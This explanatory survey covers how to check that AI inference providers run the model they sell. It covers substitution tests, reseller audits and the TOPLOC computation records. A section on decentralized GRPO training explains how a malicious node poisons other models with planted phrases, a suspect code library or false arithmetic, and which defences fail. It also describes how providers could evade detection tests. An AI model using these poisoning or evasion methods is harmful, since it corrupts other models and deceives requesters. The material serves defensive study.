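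In simulations with about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected compression or a hidden watermark 77% of the time. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to nine companies' versions of four of Meta's Llama models, for a total of 31 endpoints (one company's version of one model). Eleven endpoints returned answers that differed from those of Meta's published models. Each audit cost less than $1.

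Some differences were as large as those caused by switching to an unrelated model. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their answers varied less than they should have. But a provider running the correct model would produce the same effect if it ignored the requested randomness setting. One of the researchers co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, though the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

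### Resellers of closed models

Many requesters buy access to closed models, such as OpenAI's, through resellers that are cheaper or available in more countries. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 such services in the code of 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. Eleven (46%) matched a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were unusually different from the model's official answers.

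Errors in the test are unlikely to explain most of these mismatches. When the researchers knew which model was running, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, a test of 24 endpoints would produce less than one false flag on average. Some mismatches are consistent with a provider trying to save money. For example, answers from GPT-5 endpoints at two services resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. That motive doesn't fit other mismatches, in which one service's GPT-4o-mini looked like the larger GPT-4o and another's GPT-5-mini looked like GPT-5.

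An endpoint can match the advertised model and still be less accurate than the official service. All three services' Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints matched that model, yet they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Conversely, one service appeared to substitute Qwen2.5-7B for GPT-4o-mini, but Qwen2.5-7B scored within two percentage points of GPT-4o-mini on a set of difficult science questions.

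The most recent measurement, *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that the official version answered correctly and at least two cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times. Nine resellers' accuracy differed significantly from the official service's on at least one model. In the worst case, a reseller's Opus 5 answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official version.

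Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price deviated, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. This is only weak evidence that low prices signal substitution, because a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time and the researchers did not choose the resellers at random. When they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, six of the nine deviated again, and two others deviated for the first time.

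A reseller can also overcharge without changing the model. For identical requests, five resellers reported thousands more input tokens than the official service, in one case 4,416 instead of 36. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of the five resellers, which had charged for the extra tokens. The reseller may have added hidden instructions to each request or inflated the count.

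### Why a deviation does not prove intent

These studies measure whether a provider's answers differ from a reference, but an honest provider's answers can differ too. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences between companies that host the same open model, including compression, safety filters and how much text the model accepts. Some of these choices save money, but a provider that discloses them isn't deceiving anyone. A provider may also send requests to another version of a model by mistake or because the usual one is overloaded.

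Added instructions alone can greatly change how a model responds. In an early trial by Wu and colleagues, Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 after they removed an instruction about when to refuse. One reseller later deviated only in that its Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless requests. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised model name and the fingerprint a "deceptive model claim", but state that it doesn't establish the operator's intent.

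A dishonest provider can exploit this uncertainty by substituting only some answers. Cai and colleagues found that when a compressed model wrote 20% of the answers, the test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged the provider no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test rarely detected compression even when the compressed model wrote every answer, though it had performed much better in the original simulations. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and answer them with the real model.

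*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, separates partial substitution from honest differences in settings. It gives each answer a score:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An answer has a high surprise score if the promised model assigns its words a low probability. A provider's settings usually shift the scores of all its answers, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers with very high scores. The test first corrects for the shift by adjusting the assumed randomness setting until the scores average about zero. It then flags the provider if more answers still score above 3 than an honest provider's settings would produce.

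When a provider substituted 10% of its answers, *API-TAIL* caught it with 200 requests at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. Older tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, caught none. *API-TAIL* had a false alarm rate of at most 6.9% on each of 26 real endpoints that the researchers treated as honest based on the providers' documentation and a brief check of their settings, though some may not have been honest. In one set-up, it never detected a provider that took 10% of its answers from the previous version of the same model. It also requires a copy of the promised model, so it can't be used to check closed models.

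### A record of the model's internal values

A cooperating provider can supply better evidence than text, for example by running the model inside trusted hardware, a sealed part of the processor that certifies which program is running. Cai and colleagues measured a slowdown of less than 3% when the machine handled 64 requests at once. However, the requester must trust the hardware's manufacturer, and the provider needs suitable chips.

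In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the provider uses ordinary hardware and sends a small record of the computation with each answer. At each token, a language model's last layer produces a list of thousands of numbers, which depend on the model, the prompt and the numerical precision. For every 32 new tokens, the provider takes one of these lists and records its 128 largest numbers. Rounding affects large numbers less than small ones, so the large ones come out nearly the same on different GPUs.

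The record must also show where in the list each number was. To save space, TOPLOC stores the coefficients of a curve that passes through all 128 points. With two points, the curve is a straight line. If position 3 holds 10 and position 7 holds 18, the line is 2x + 4, and the provider can store 2 and 4 instead of two positions and two values. The real curve has 128 coefficients, and the whole record takes 258 bytes.

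To check an answer, a verifier does the following:

1. It runs its own copy of the model on the prompt and the finished answer. Because it already has the whole text, it can process all the tokens at once, which is up to 100 times faster than writing them one by one.
2. It finds the 128 largest numbers in its own list and uses the curve to look up the provider's values at those positions.
3. It compares the scale (exponent) of each pair of numbers, and the digits of the pairs whose scales match. The answer fails if more than 38 scales differ or if the digits differ too much on average.

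In the tests, honest answers had at most 28 mismatched scales, even when provider and verifier used different GPUs and software. Hidden instructions caused at least 67 mismatches, and a different model caused at least 125. TOPLOC therefore had no false positives or false negatives. Ong and colleagues chose the limits after examining some of the same results, which makes the perfect score weaker evidence, but the gap between 28 and 67 leaves a good margin. For a 13-billion-parameter model, making the record took 0.26 milliseconds per token and a check took 81 milliseconds, whereas a cryptographic proof takes about 16 minutes per token.

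Smaller changes are harder to detect. The detection margin was narrow when the provider used 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and slight fine-tuning or a minor change to the prompt could go undetected. A requester could also cheat by searching for prompts whose rounding errors make an honest provider fail the check.

The most serious gap is that the record shows which model processed the text, which may not be the model that generated it. A provider can generate the answer with a small model and then run the large model over it once, as the verifier does. This produces a valid record and takes far less compute than generating the answer with the large model.

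### Outside machines in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, the company that developed TOPLOC, used it in training a 32-billion-parameter model partly on outsiders' computers. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts mathematics and programming problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. The outsiders' computers only generated the attempts, while the company's own machines checked them and updated the model, so no outsider could send a false gradient.

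Making the TOPLOC records slowed the performers by about 1%. The verifiers could save work by spot-checking the answers, with a penalty for any that failed.

Several further checks dealt with ways of saving work that TOPLOC can't detect:

- To find answers by a smaller model, the verifiers looked at how likely the large model considered each token. Most tokens that it wrote itself have a high probability, while a smaller model's text also contains a cluster of tokens with a probability near zero.
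- A performer could save time by cutting answers short. Each answer therefore had to reach the maximum length or end with a stop marker that the model gave a probability above 10%.
- To stop performers from picking easy problems, a formula based on the performer's address and the training step determined which problems it received.

### How a correct answer can carry harmful text

If a requester trains on the text it receives, a performer can use that text to poison the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied groups of computers (nodes) that each train a copy of a model and share the answers they generate. The nodes exchange only text, but each trains on all the answers.

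They use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the method behind INTELLECT-2 as well. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a simple program gives each one a reward, usually 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then calculates how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

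If one answer in four is correct, its advantage is (1 − 0.25)/0.43 = 1.7, and each wrong answer's is −0.6. Training makes every token in the correct answer more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so an attacker can put an irrelevant sentence before a correct solution, and the model will learn both.

Nodes can divide the work vertically or horizontally. In vertical training, each node picks its own problems and writes the whole group of answers to each one. In horizontal training, all nodes work on the same problems, and each writes some of the answers in every group. An attacker has more power in vertical training because it controls whole groups and can decide which answers its poisoned ones are compared with.

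Suppose a share c of a group's answers are poisoned but correct, and the rest are wrong. The average reward is c and the standard deviation is √(c(1 − c)), so each poisoned answer has an advantage of √((1 − c)/c). Multiplying this by c gives their combined effect:

c · √((1 − c)/c) = √(c(1 − c))

The effect is largest when c is one half, so a vertical attacker does best by filling half of each group with poisoned answers and the other half with nonsense. At c = 0.2, the effect is still 80% of the maximum. If every answer in a group is correct, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. Horizontal attacks therefore weaken as the honest nodes improve.

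### Four attacks and two defences

The main experiments had three honest nodes and one attacker, all training models with 1.5 billion parameters. In each round they generated 12 answers to each of 32 problems. Within 20 rounds, the attacker could get its content into more than 60% of the honest nodes' answers. The table shows how successful each attack was over 100 rounds, and whether two defences stopped it.

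| What the attacker taught | Result without a defence | Token check | Judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the reasoning with "All hail to the thief" | Almost 100% of honest nodes' answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Load a code library that the attacker might control | Over 50% | Stopped | Stopped |
| Write that 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 is 5 | About 90% | Not stopped | Worked at first, but the models unlearned it after round 50 |
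| Write needlessly long solutions | More than twice the normal length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

Hiding the correct answers from the nodes doesn't prevent these attacks. The attacker can solve each problem several times and use the most common result, which worked about as well as using the correct answers in the two attacks tested this way. When attackers made up a very small share of the nodes, horizontal attacks failed, while the vertical arithmetic attack lost little of its effect.

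The token check works only if all nodes have the same model. Each node runs the incoming answers through its copy and rejects any that contain a token outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. The check rejects an irrelevant phrase but accepts a false sum, because "5" is a fairly plausible number after "2 + 2 =".

The judge is a separate model with 14 billion parameters that reads each answer and cancels the reward if it finds mistakes or irrelevant content. When asked to explain its criticism first, it accepted fewer than 4% of the poisoned answers in a separate test, but it also rejected about a quarter of the good solutions, which would slow honest learning. When it gave only a verdict, it accepted 95% of good solutions but also 86% of those with the irrelevant phrase. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters, accepted 37% of the solutions with that phrase even when it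 explained its criticism. Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who write text designed to fool the judge.

To produce overlong answers, the attacker generated 80 solutions to each problem with the shared model and submitted the longest correct one. These answers contained nothing false or unlikely, so neither defence stopped them. A length limit would help, but it has to suit the task because some problems need long solutions.

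Exact repetition might close this gap. If all nodes used software that gives identical results on every machine, like Verde's, and published the random seed for each answer, any node could regenerate an answer and reject it if the results differed. An attacker that had to use an assigned seed also couldn't choose among 80 attempts. INTELLECT-2 fixed the choice of problems in a similar way, which would hinder the arithmetic attack because that attack depends on picking problems that involve 2 + 2. The paper describes no such rule for the random choices within an answer.

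### Why false answers accumulate in training

In ordinary inference, one false answer doesn't affect the next. If a provider substitutes 10% of its answers, the share of substitutes stays at 10% however long this continues. If the requester finds out, it can change providers and get correct answers immediately. The old answers may still do harm if someone has acted on them or published results based on them, as with the research that relied on resellers.

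In shared training, one malicious node in four was enough to put a phrase into almost all of the honest nodes' answers. Once an honest model has learned the phrase, its correct solutions contain it and still earn the full reward, so they help spread it to the other models. Removing the attacker at that point wouldn't remove the phrase, because a reward for correct final answers doesn't penalize it. False arithmetic is easier to unlearn because it often leads to a wrong final answer. The nodes would have to return to a copy of the model from before the attack to be sure of removing either.

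Waiting for more evidence therefore does much more harm in training. In its hardest short-answer test, *API-TAIL* detected 10% substitution 33% of the time with 200 requests and 62% with 400, and the delay only meant receiving a few more substitute answers. In the poisoning experiments, 20 rounds produced 7,680 answers, about 1,900 of them from the attacker. That would be plenty of evidence, but by then most of the honest nodes' answers could already be poisoned.
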